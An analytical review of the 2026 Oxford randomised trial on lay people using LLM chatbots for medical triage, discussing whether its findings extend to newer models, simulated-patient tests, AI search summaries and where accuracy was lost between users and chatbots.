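# Whether the Oxford findings on chatbot medical advice apply to newer models and dedicated health products

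## The Oxford trial and its results

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text to produce text. By early 2026, ChatGPT alone was receiving more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial of whether chatbots help people assess medical problems. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they would go for help. Some were given a chatbot, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home. The people with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than the others, and they were worse at naming a condition that could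 explain the symptoms. The chatbots ran on models from 2024. Developers have since released newer models, and companies now offer tools built for health questions, so people dispute how far the results apply.

LLMs already scored well enough on medical questions to pass the US licensing exam, and Bean and colleagues cite proposals to make chatbots a "new front door" to health care, a first point of contact for people without medical training. But exam questions include the relevant facts, while a person with stomach pain has to decide what to type and then interpret the reply. Two studies of professionals that the paper cites had given some grounds for caution. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it. In the other, doctors with an LLM did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without. In both studies, the AI did better on its own.

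### The vignettes and the right answers

The researchers wrote ten new vignettes, which are medical scenarios that a participant or a model judges as if they were real. The vignettes were new so that the texts could not have been in any model's training data, and they covered common conditions whose symptoms a layperson can describe. The mildest were a common cold and allergic rhinitis (such as hay fever). The most serious included a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The other six were tinnitus, ulcerative colitis, renal colic (pain usually caused by a kidney stone), gallstones, pneumonia and anaemia.

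Each vignette addressed the reader as "you" and had three parts: the symptoms with a short history, some details of the patient's life, and a medical background that included smoking, drinking and diet. In one, the participant played a 20-year-old electrical engineering student with no long-term illness who got a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. Every vignette deliberately included details the case didn't require, such as the student's degree subject, because a real patient also has to work out which facts matter.

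Participants then answered two questions. The first asked which healthcare service they needed and offered five levels:

- self-care, for problems that people can manage without a professional;
- a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), for problems that need medical advice but not urgently;
- urgent primary care, for problems that a professional should see quickly but that do not need a hospital;
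- accident and emergency (A&E), for problems that need hospital treatment;
- an ambulance, for patients who need treatment on the way to hospital.

The participant's choice among these is the disposition. Making that choice is triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and where. The second question asked participants to name all the medical conditions they considered relevant to the decision.

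Seven doctors with an average of 24 years in practice set the right answers. Five were general practitioners and two were intensive care specialists. Three of the seven revised draft vignettes, which were based on clinical summaries by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, until they agreed on a single best disposition for each. The other four read the finished vignettes without knowing the intended answers and listed the diagnoses they would consider, along with "red flag" conditions, the more serious possibilities. The researchers merged the four lists for each vignette and counted any diagnosis on the merged list as a relevant condition.

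The scoring is stricter for dispositions than for conditions. A disposition counts as correct only if it matches the doctors' choice exactly, so a random guess succeeds one time in five, and a participant who picks A&E when the answer is an ambulance gets no credit. An answer about conditions counts as correct if any condition it names is on the list, even if the others are wrong. Naming more conditions therefore improves the chance of a match, but participants named only 1.33 on average.

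### Participants, arms and models

The researchers recruited English-speaking adults through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies and that helped fund this one. Data collection ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024, and each participant received £2.25. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four arms and balanced each arm to resemble the UK's adult population. Each participant judged at most two vignettes, and collection continued until every arm had 600 responses, for a total of 2,400.

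A technical fault left some chatbot users in the trial without any reply, and the researchers had to replace 98 people. They also excluded 493 people who started but never finished, 392 of whom got no further than the opening survey. The other 101 were spread fairly evenly over the four arms, with 20 to 30 in each, so people leaving one arm in frustration are unlikely to have skewed the comparison.

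Three arms had a chatbot, each running a different model. The researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-4o because it had the largest public following. They chose Meta's Llama 3 because its weights are open, so anyone can download and adapt it, which made it a likely base for specialised medical systems. (*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), a later analysis of conversations from the trial, gives the version as Llama 3 70B.) Cohere's Command R+ searches the internet for material before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation), which might make answers more reliable. Although the researchers had health products in mind when they picked the models, participants in the Llama 3 arm used the general model, and no arm had a product built for medical use.

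Participants typed into a chat window made for the study, not the ChatGPT app. The window sent their messages to the model through a programming interface, and participants did not know which model they were using. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, a report on an earlier version of the paper, notes that the models ran without the background instructions that a consumer product normally adds, and that these instructions can change how a model deals with its user.

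The fourth arm was the control group, whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Bean and colleagues note that AI summaries in search results were still limited in late 2024, so the chatbots were compared mostly with ordinary web pages. A few participants did not follow their instructions. The researchers kept them in their original arms, so the results measure the effect of telling people to use a chatbot, which differs slightly from the effect of using one.

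### What the models scored alone

To measure what the models could do without users, the researchers gave each one the full text of a vignette and asked it the same two questions. They did this 60 times for each vignette, or 600 times per model. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%.

| Arm | Participants | Model alone: relevant condition | Model alone: right disposition | Relevant conditions named per participant response (95% interval) | Participants' disposition compared with control |
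|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 340 | 94.7% | 64.7% | 0.42–0.54 | no significant difference (P = 0.683) |
| Llama 3 | 343 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 0.39–0.50 | no significant difference (P = 0.560) |
| Command R+ | 314 | 90.8% | 55.5% | 0.34–0.43 | no significant difference (P = 0.861) |
| Control | 301 | – | – | 0.55–0.67 | – |

Llama 3 was the outlier: it almost always named a relevant condition but got the disposition wrong more often than right. Identifying a possible illness and choosing how urgently to act on it are evidently separate abilities in these models.

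Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online in *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* that she found the comparison between models alone and models with users somewhat misleading, since people with expertise had probably written the queries for the models alone. She has a point, although the researchers gave the models the same vignette that participants had, rather than specially crafted prompts. The score for a model alone shows what it can do with a complete and orderly account of the case, so it does not predict what a layperson would get out of the model.

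### What people achieved with them

Participants using a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Bean and colleagues show each arm's percentage in a chart, but the only number they state is this upper limit. The control group reached 47%, according to heise online and The Decoder. Each chatbot arm did significantly worse than the control group, and chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in a thousand.

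In the paper, participants in the control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The control group's success rate was 47%, or 47 successes for every 53 failures, which gives odds of about 0.89. Dividing by 1.76 gives odds of about 0.50 for the chatbot users, or one success for every two failures, a success rate of roughly 33.5%. The control group was thus about 1.4 times as likely to succeed. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* reported the 1.76 figure as "76% more likely", nearly double the real difference. The control group also did better on the red-flag conditions, where the paper gives a ratio of 1.57.

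There was no such gap on disposition, where the differences between each chatbot arm and the control group were well within what chance could produce. No chatbot arm scored above 44.2%, and the rate over all four arms was 43.0%, plus or minus two points. That is about twice what guessing would achieve, but most people still chose wrongly.

The trial is good evidence against chatbots having a large benefit for disposition, but it could have missed a small benefit or a small harm. With 600 responses per arm, the margin of error on a difference between two arms is about six percentage points in either direction. The true margin is probably a little wider, because most participants contributed two responses and the tests treat all responses as independent.

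In all four arms, participants tended to choose less urgent care than the case needed, an error called under-triage when a chatbot or a nurse makes it in giving advice. Chatbot users were no worse than the control group in this respect. If anything, those with GPT-4o leaned slightly towards more urgent care. A response drawn at random from their arm would be more urgent than one from the control group about 54% of the time, with ties counted as half, but the researchers did not treat the difference as significant.

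The results therefore differed between the two outcomes, but summaries of the trial often treat them as the same. The abstract, for example, describes the chatbot users' results on both as "no better than the control group". That is accurate for disposition but understates the result for conditions, where the chatbot users did worse.

The two measures also differ in how much accuracy was lost between model and user. Accuracy on conditions fell from about 95% for the models alone to about a third for participants using them. Based on the transcripts, Bean and colleagues attribute this fall both to what users left out and to what they failed to take from the replies. Accuracy on disposition had less room to fall, because the models alone scored only 56.3%. For Llama 3, the gap between the model's 48.8% and participants' scores was not statistically significant. Even with perfect communication,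 users of these models would have been wrong in more than two cases out of five. Disposition is arguably more important for a sick person, since someone who goes to A&E with the wrong diagnosis in mind will still see a doctor there.

Participants' opinions of LLMs did not match how well they did on the task. Afterward, people in the GPT-4o arm were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes. They were about as confident in their own answers as the control group was.

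### Stronger words outside the journal

The paper concludes that none of the models it tested was ready for use in direct patient care. Oxford's publicity went further, but inconsistently. The press release by Bean, Rocher and colleagues, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), describes chatbots as "less helpful than search engines", then a few paragraphs later as "no better than traditional methods". The first description fits the result on conditions, except that the control group could use any source, not only a search engine. The second fits the result on disposition.

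On their research group's website, Bean, Payne and colleagues wrote that chatbots "still make terrible doctors" and that "people are better off not using chatbots". The trial supports this advice for people trying to identify an illness, but it found no detectable difference between using and not using a chatbot for people deciding whether to go to hospital.

Rebecca Payne, a GP and the paper's second author, warned in the press release that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous", because it can give a wrong diagnosis or fail to recognise an emergency. The University of Oxford repeated the warning on its news page. Individual conversations support her warning. When two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, it correctly told one to seek emergency care but suggested that the other rest in a dark room. However, people without a chatbot also underestimated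 urgency, and the trial gives no sign that chatbots made this worse.

Oxford's Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences also misdescribed the trial. It told readers that chatbots can give potentially dangerous advice "when users seek help with their own symptoms", but nobody in the trial had the symptoms in question. The publisher's summary, on Nature Asia, is closer to the paper. It reports both percentages, says they were no better than the control group's, and attributes the failures to both users and models.

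Payne was more exact in her own Gavi article, *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. She wrote that chatbot users were less likely to identify the right condition and, separately, that they were no better at finding the right place to seek care.

### The authors' caveat about newer systems

Bean and colleagues say that they tested models from a single point in time and that their work "can only provide a lower bound on performance". They write that newer models, models that reason at length before answering, and models specialised for medicine would probably score higher on medical benchmarks. It is unclear, in their view, whether these gains would help real users or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it.

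"Lower bound" is a slightly awkward term here because, taken literally, it means that people using later systems will do at least as well as people did in 2024, which the trial cannot establish. A newer model might have more medical knowledge but produce longer replies, making the important sentence harder to find. The second half of the caveat is the better guide because it allows for either better or worse results. The researchers recommend testing with human users before any deployment, partly because neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients had predicted how the trial's participants would do.

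Adam Mahdi, the senior author, is less tentative about the source of the difficulty. "The problem was interaction with people," he told Science News, which described the models as state of the art in late 2024 and so accurate that their medical knowledge would be hard to improve. That assessment is fair for identifying conditions, where the models scored near 95% on their own, but much less convincing for disposition, where they chose the right level of care in 56% of cases. A better model could raise users' disposition scores even if people typed and read just as they did in 2024.

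In response to the trial, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had phased out the version in the study and that its current models were significantly better at health questions, as reported in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The company cited internal data showing fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. Payne anticipated the objection in her article for Gavi, writing that studies of newer versions in patient triage suggest the same problems remain. Neither reply settles the question the authors left open, because an error rate measures the model's answers, and the Oxford participants often did not end up with the answer that the model could have given.

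## What has to be true for the result to apply to other systems

The Oxford participants used models from 2024. To conclude that people would do no better with the chatbots of 2026, one needs an argument that connects the two. The trial's authors and commentators have supplied most of one, in pieces:

1. The models already had enough medical knowledge to give the right answers.
2. The losses arose in the exchange with users, who left out facts or did not use what the chatbot told them.
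3. More medical knowledge does not repair that exchange.

Therefore, better models will not help users.

### How well the premises hold

The claim that the models knew enough fits naming a condition far better than choosing a disposition, meaning where to seek care. The models alone scored about 95% on conditions, so perfect knowledge would have added only five points, while their users scored some 60 points below them. On disposition the models scored 56%, so perfect knowledge would have added 44 points, while their users scored only about 13 points below them. These gaps are not causal estimates, since a user can be right when the model is wrong. Still, they show that better medical judgement had much more room to help people choose between a GP and A&E than to help them name an illness.

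Failures of communication are also hard to separate from failures of knowledge. One participant told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and it advised rest in a dark room. Another added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o sent them to emergency care. Bean and colleagues present the pair as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. The sudden onset was an important detail, but the first participant's three symptoms were already a reason to worry about meningitis. A model with better judgement might have warned that participant without being told about the sudden onset.

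The third premise is plausible if it is only about knowledge, because knowing more about gallstones does not make a chatbot ask where the pain is. But developers change more than medical knowledge between versions, and a newer model may ask more questions or put the urgent advice first. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, showed how easily such behaviour can change. They sent four scripted patients' messages to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The researchers then added a short instruction to ask first, which contained no facts about the four cases, and none of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice.

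That experiment was small, with one run per case and no human users, and the models still often failed to ask for the decisive fact. But it shows that the list above omits the assumption that newer systems converse with laypeople much as the 2024 models did. The Oxford trial cannot establish this. If the assumption is false, newer systems may still not help people, and someone would have to test them to find out.

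### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

Mahdi, the trial's senior author, comes close to stating the first two premises. He told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge" but that people struggle to get useful advice from it. Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist at the University of North Carolina's Renaissance Computing Institute, told VentureBeat that she would emphasize the interaction between people and technology, not "the machinery". She said that patients leave things out because they do not know what is relevant, or lie because they are embarrassed, so clinicians learn to ask questions in a certain way and to repeat them.

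Bean, the trial's lead author, told The New York Times, in an article that The Star republished, that users should not necessarily have to write the perfect question and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do. His comments leave room for a better-designed chatbot to help, although the verdict on his research group's website, which is about chatbots in general, does not mention that possibility.

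In the same article, an unnamed OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's current models were more accurate than the older one and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. The second claim is more relevant here because it concerns the exchange between user and chatbot, but how often a model asks questions does not show whether it asks the right ones. Meta did not respond to The New York Times's request for comment.

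The oncologist Vinay Prasad has argued that such studies generally come too late. Prasad (2026) called a different paper on medical AI "already obsolete" because at least four months had passed between its last tests and its publication. The gap for the Oxford trial was almost 16 months. A result's age is a good reason to doubt that it still holds, but it is not evidence that the result has changed, and half of what the trial tested was people, who have not changed since 2024 the way the models have.

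Scott Lucas, vice president for device safety at the patient safety organisation ECRI, told Science News that models and users may eventually become sophisticated enough to close the gap, but that relying solely on a commercial LLM for clinical purposes is currently unsafe.

### What each kind of test can show

Much of the dispute comes from people citing different kinds of test. Five are common, and they differ mainly in who supplies the facts.

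| Test | Who supplies the facts | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | An examiner | Whether the model has medical knowledge | Any conversation |
| Model alone | A researcher, who enters the full vignette | Whether the model can judge this case from complete facts | What a layperson would type, and how they would read the reply |
| Simulated patients | A second language model | How the model behaves over a conversation | The ways real people omit, misread or ignore things |
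| Lay users with vignettes | A person who has read about the case | Whether the chatbot changes people's decisions, if there is a control group | Pain, fear and the need to notice one's own symptoms |
| People with real symptoms | The patient | What people do when they are ill | Often a certain right answer or a fair comparison group |

The tests lower in the table give stronger evidence about whether a chatbot helps the public, but they are also more expensive and riskier. Bean and colleagues used vignettes to limit the risk to participants, and they suggest moving to more realistic tests once chatbots succeed on vignettes. In a release from the Oxford Internet Institute, Mahdi compared such testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

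Tests of a model alone can still rule a system out. If a model picks the wrong level of care from a complete account of the case, smoother conversation will not make its advice reliable. But scores on these tests also depend on how the questions are asked. Bean and colleagues put their two questions to the models in separate prompts, partly because the models were less likely to stick to the multiple-choice options when they received both at once. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) mainly argues that format affects the results. Its title is more moderate than that of an earlier version, which blamed format and "not model capability". A modest difference between two studies of models alone may therefore come from the questions rather than the models.

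### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. One test was MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, limited to the 236 questions that mentioned a condition on the doctors' lists. The models mostly reached the pass mark of about 60%. The researchers compared these scores with the results of participants who used the same model, for each vignette and both outcomes. The exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons.

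Models' exam scores on a topic were largely uncorrelated with their users' scores on the matching vignette, so a high exam score did little to indicate where users would do well. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the vignette.

This finding shows only that the topics on which a model did well in the exam were not the ones on which its users did well. Some of the exam scores were also imprecise because they were based on few questions, with six on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, and this noise weakens any correlation. The study tested three models of the same generation, so it could hardly show whether a model with much more medical knowledge overall would help its users more.

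To simulate patients, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, put the vignette into lay language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It then consulted one of the three models and answered the trial's two questions. The researchers ran this ten times for each combination of vignette and model, for a total of 300 conversations.

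The simulated patients chose the right disposition in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. They did about as well on disposition as the models alone, so the simulation reproduced none of the drop in performance seen with people. On conditions, it reproduced a little over half of the drop. The simulated patients also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of vignette and model, either all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one.

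A test that overstates every system's accuracy can still be useful if it shows which cases are hard. To check this, the researchers fitted a line predicting people's accuracy on each vignette from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did ten points better on one vignette than another, people also did ten points better. For disposition, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+, and only the margin of error for GPT-4o clearly excluded zero. For conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, showing essentially no relationship.

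With ten vignettes per model, the margins of error are as wide as 0.51 in either direction. The researchers also tried only one simulator, although they based its instructions on what they considered the best existing method. The result is a good reason to distrust simulated patients until someone has checked them against people, but it does not prove that every simulator will fail.

### Simulated patients in 2026

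Researchers have continued to use simulated patients. *Ask or Answer* (2026), on chatbots that respond to health misinformation, gives the cost and difficulty of recruiting real users as a reason. People checked whether its simulator kept to the assigned level of health literacy and strength of belief, but a simulator can follow these instructions without behaving much like a person.

Larger evaluations have the same limitation. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tested ten models on 1,200 scenarios in which a simulated patient talks to an assistant that can book appointments and handle prescriptions. A panel of language models marked the conversations, and clinicians checked the marking and judged how realistic the conversations were. The pass rate for triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. This is evidence that better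 models do better in conversation and not only in exams, but no layperson had to describe a symptom or act on a reply. *SIM-UT* (2026) also used simulated users, testing three health chatbots, including a diabetes and lifestyle coach for Kenya, over almost 6,000 turns of conversation.

Some evaluations add human judges, but judging a chatbot differs from using one. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and two people without clinical training rated how two triage tools communicated with patients. The two groups' ratings barely correlated, at 0.13 for one tool and −0.12 for the other. Clinicians gave one tool close to full marks on most communication measures, which left little variation to correlate, so the figures may exaggerate the disagreement. Even so, they give little support for using clinicians' approval as a substitute for laypeople's experience.

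Direct comparisons with real people suggest why simulated patients tend to make chatbots look better than they are. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users write longer and more readable messages than real ones, make fewer grammatical errors and give the chatbot much more positive feedback. According to the paper, tests with such users may therefore overestimate chatbots. It also found that a simulator trained on real users' messages behaved more like real users, so the problem may be fixable. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compared simulated and human patients with depression and similarly found the simulated ones wordier, less varied and quicker to become positive.

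*ProMed* (2025), which describes a method for training medical models to ask questions, defends the use of simulated patients. It calls them "reliable participants" because their answers address the doctor's questions and agree with the facts of the case. These properties are useful for training a model but a drawback for predicting how the public will fare, because part of the difficulty in the Oxford study was that people did not reliably supply the relevant facts.

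### What "search" means now

The trial's result also depends on what the control group used. Participants' comments indicated that those who started with a search engine often ended up on the NHS website. So although news reports often described the control group as people using Google, the trial largely compared chatbots with pages the NHS had written for the public.

Search results in 2026 often begin with an AI-written answer, such as Google's AI Overviews, which its Gemini model writes with links to web pages. Google's *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews* announced their extension to the UK, and Landi's (2024) *Google bringing artificial intelligence-powered search results to UK* reported the launch on 15 August 2024. The Oxford researchers began collecting data six days later. Google planned to introduce the feature over several weeks, so some people in the control group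 may have seen an AI-written answer, though probably not many.

The most detailed evidence on the quality of these answers comes from the US. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, for which doctors wrote marking criteria. An Overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions. The Overviews earned only 38.2% of the available points, mainly because they left out things the doctors wanted included. Where the doctors had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of Overviews made at least one such claim. They did much better on emergencies, advising care with appropriate urgency for 94.9% of the 413 questions that tested this.

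These figures do not show that Overviews leave people worse informed than ordinary links. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to mark the Overviews against the doctors' criteria, but did not mark the web pages below them. Their questions were also longer than typical searches. They did find that Overviews cited commercial health publishers more often, and government health services and academic medical centres less often, than the top ordinary results did. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements they could check. For someone who would otherwise have clicked through to the NHS, the Overview may be less reliable than the page they would have read.

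Other audits have found similar problems. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. The Overview was inconsistent with Google's featured snippet, a highlighted extract from a web page, in 33% of cases, and only 11% of Overviews included medical safeguards. The Guardian found errors that could do serious harm. One Overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of standard advice (Health Tech World, *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals*, 2026). According to Search Engine Journal, Google replied that the "vast majority" of Overviews are factual and helpful, and disputed the examples as incomplete screenshots. But it removed the Overviews for two searches about liver tests (Gizmodo, *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI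 Overviews*, 2026).

The Overviews are improving along with the model behind them. The AI company Oumi rated 85% of them accurate under Gemini 2 and 91% under Gemini 3, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews*, though the questions were not specifically about health. The Overviews may also be no worse than some specialised products. In *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, clinicians reviewed answers to 100 questions that doctors had asked in practice, and Google's Overview did about as well as two AI tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

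If the Oxford trial were repeated with the same instructions, many people in the control group would therefore be using an LLM too. If the gap in identifying conditions disappeared, it could be because chatbots had become more helpful, or because people in the control group had stopped at the AI Overview and no longer reached the NHS page. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to record what the control group read, or add a group that sees only ordinary web pages.

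## Where information was lost between users and chatbots

A common reading of the Oxford trial is that people failed because they could not describe the symptoms. Science News blamed the chatbots' poor results on "how volunteers prompted them" in a subheading, and The Star reported that about half the mistakes seemed to come from user error. The title of *Medical chatbots* (2026), a post about the news coverage on the statistics blog StatsChat, leaves the cause open with the phrase "the questions or the answers".

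A later chatbot could recover most of the lost accuracy by asking for the missing facts if the failure came only from users' poor descriptions, but not if users also made poor use of good answers.

Bean and colleagues measured how often a relevant condition came up at three points: when the model alone read the vignette, during the conversation with a user, and in the user's final answer. These data allow a rough check of whether users' poor descriptions explain the lost information. Poor descriptions would lower the rate between the first point and the second. They can hardly explain a fall between the second and the third, because by then the chatbot had already named a relevant condition.

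### Two losses of similar size

To get the middle figure, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract every medical condition named in the chatbots' replies, then checked those conditions against the doctors' lists.

| Arm | Model alone | Mentioned in conversation | In users' final answers | Fall from model alone to conversation | Fall from conversation to final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% | 29.0 points | over 31.2 points |
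| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% | 32.2 points | over 32.5 points |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% | 17.6 points | over 38.7 points |
| Average | 94.9% | 68.6% | under 34.5% | 26.3 points | over 34.1 points |

The figures in the last column are minimums because the paper gives only an upper limit for the final answers. The loss after the chatbot responded was still at least as large as the loss before in every arm, though the two were nearly equal for Llama 3. The conversation figures have margins of error of about six points, so the earlier loss could actually be the larger one for GPT-4o and Llama 3, but not for Command R+, where the later loss was more than twice the earlier one.

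The Command R+ chatbot mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two chatbots, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers and were less confident in their judgements of urgency than the control group. This also fits poorly with the common reading that users' poor descriptions were the main obstacle, since one would then expect this arm to do best. Three arms are too few to show a trend, and the paper does not explain the pattern.

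These findings all concern naming a condition. The researchers did not count the same things for disposition, so the paper does not show how often the chatbots recommended the right level of care in conversation, or how often users then ignored that recommendation.

### What perfect descriptions would have gained

The same figures give an estimate of how much better descriptions could have helped. It needs one more quantity, uptake, which is whether the user's final decision reflects correct advice that the system gave. If every correct answer came from the chatbot, then:

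share of users with a correct answer = share of conversations that mentioned a relevant condition × rate of uptake

In the GPT-4o arm, at most 34.5% of answers were correct and 65.7% of conversations mentioned a relevant condition, so uptake was at most 34.5 ÷ 65.7, or 52.5%. If every user had described the case well enough for GPT-4o to match its performance alone, it would have mentioned a relevant condition in 94.7% of conversations. With uptake unchanged, at most 94.7% × 52.5%, or 49.7%, of users would have answered correctly.

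For Llama 3, uptake was at most 51.5% and the result was 51.1%. For Command R+, uptake was at most 47.1% and the result was 42.8%. The average over the three arms was about 48%.

On this estimate, perfect descriptions would have brought chatbot users only to about the level of the control group, who mostly used a search engine or the NHS website and reached 47%.

Accuracy would have improved more if users' descriptions had stayed the same but every user had passed on the relevant condition when the chatbot mentioned it. Between 65.7% and 73.2% of users would then have been correct, depending on the arm, some 20 points or more above the control group. But a participant could have achieved this by copying down every condition in the chat, since the scoring did not penalise wrong ones. The figure therefore measures how often the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, and a real patient who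 left with a list of every condition mentioned would not be much better informed.

The 48% figure depends on some assumptions, including the use of the upper limit of 34.5% for every arm. It falls to about 46% with the average of roughly 33.5% that the paper's odds ratio implies.

It also assumes that users supplied no conditions from their own knowledge, which cannot be quite right, since most adults can recognise a cold. The paper counts every condition users named, wherever they got it, although The Decoder described the 1.33 conditions in the average final answer as suggestions users had adopted. Suppose one in five users whose chatbot never mentioned a relevant condition named one anyway. They would account for about 6 of the 34.5 points. Average uptake would then be 41% instead of 50%, and perfect descriptions would have raised the total only to about 40%, which further weakens the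 common reading.

The assumption that uptake would have stayed constant is less safe, because uptake could have risen or fallen. A chatbot with all the facts might have put the right condition first and named fewer others, making the right one easier to pick out, and the result could then be well above 48%. But the conversations that never mentioned a relevant condition may have involved less familiar illnesses, which users would have been slower to accept. The trial did not test either possibility, because it did not assign some users to give full descriptions and others to give partial ones.

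### What users left out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the 1,800 conversations to see what went wrong, choosing one at random for each combination of model and vignette. They recorded whether the user's first message contained enough information to identify the condition, whether the user had supplied enough by the end, how accurate the model's suggestions were, and whether the user followed its recommendation.

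In 16 of the 30 conversations, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked; in the other nine, the user added none. The seven conversations fit what Mahdi told Science News, that people tend to give out information slowly rather than all at once.

The claim that users were at fault about half the time presumably comes from these 16 conversations, but they show only that the user's first message was incomplete. Some users added the missing information later, and a chatbot can sometimes name a relevant condition from a partial account. The nine conversations in which the user never added anything are a better measure of lasting omissions, and they are less than a third of the sample.

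The sample is also very small. With 16 of 30 first messages incomplete, the true share among all the conversations could plausibly be from 36% to 70%. For the nine, the range is about 17% to 48%. Because there was only one conversation per combination, the sample can't show whether users left out more with one model than another, or whether some illnesses were harder to describe. The paper's main text also does not report how many of the 30 users followed the model's recommendation, which would have helped check the later loss.

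The researchers' main example of an omission comes from the gallstones vignette. According to VentureBeat, the participant told Command R+ about "severe stomach pains" that lasted up to an hour, could cause vomiting and seemed to coincide with a takeaway. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. Bean and colleagues point out that the message left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain, all of which might have pointed to gallstones.

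The participant left out important facts, but the model also made little use of the ones in the message. The message called the pain severe and mentioned a takeaway, which is often fatty. Bouts of severe pain after fatty food are a typical sign of gallstones, so a doctor given the same information would probably have considered them, or at least asked where it hurt.

One user deliberately held back information and later used it to test the conditions the model suggested. Several users mainly asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model was likely to say. When the models were tested alone, they were asked directly to name the relevant conditions. Some of the drop in performance between the models alone and the conversations may therefore come from what users asked, even when they described the symptoms well. Participants had also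 read about the symptoms rather than felt them, which could have changed what they left out.

People may also tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues asked 500 people to write simulated reports of unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms, according to the University of Würzburg's account of the study. They led participants to believe that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the reports. Reports for doctors averaged about 255 characters and those for chatbots about 228, according to Medical Dialogues' *Incomplete Symptom Reporting to AI May Affect Health Assessments, Study Suggests*.

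That is a difference of 11%, or roughly one short phrase. That is enough to say that a headache came on suddenly, but length alone does not show whether people left out important facts. The difference does suggest that people can describe symptoms somewhat more fully than they do for a chatbot. The gallstones message had only about 110 characters, less than half the average for either reader.

How much an omission reduces a model's accuracy depends on what other information the model has. *MedClarify* (2026), which presents a system that asks follow-up questions, tested the effect of removing one kind of information at a time from written medical cases. Removing the symptoms reduced an LLM's diagnostic accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, while removing laboratory results reduced it by 19.8. But those cases came from exam questions and a medical journal, among other sources, and a model without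 the symptoms could often still use test results or scans. The Oxford vignettes described people at home who had only their symptoms and history to report, so a missing symptom probably reduced accuracy more there.

### How the models answered

The second fault was that the models sometimes gave very different answers to similar messages. In the best-known example, two participants described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to rest.

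The participant who got the emergency advice had described the headache as the worst ever and said twice that it came on suddenly. The other participant had described it only as terrible, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said, according to The Star.

These words matter to a doctor because a sudden headache that is the worst of someone's life is the textbook description of this kind of bleeding. A model should therefore respond strongly to them. The inconsistency is troubling mainly because the other participant got such a reassuring answer.

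The wording may not have caused the difference between the two replies. LLMs normally choose their words partly at random, so the same message can draw different replies. Someone would have to send each message to GPT-4o many times to find out how much the word "suddenly" changed the advice. Mahdi told Science News that the reason for the change is unknown.

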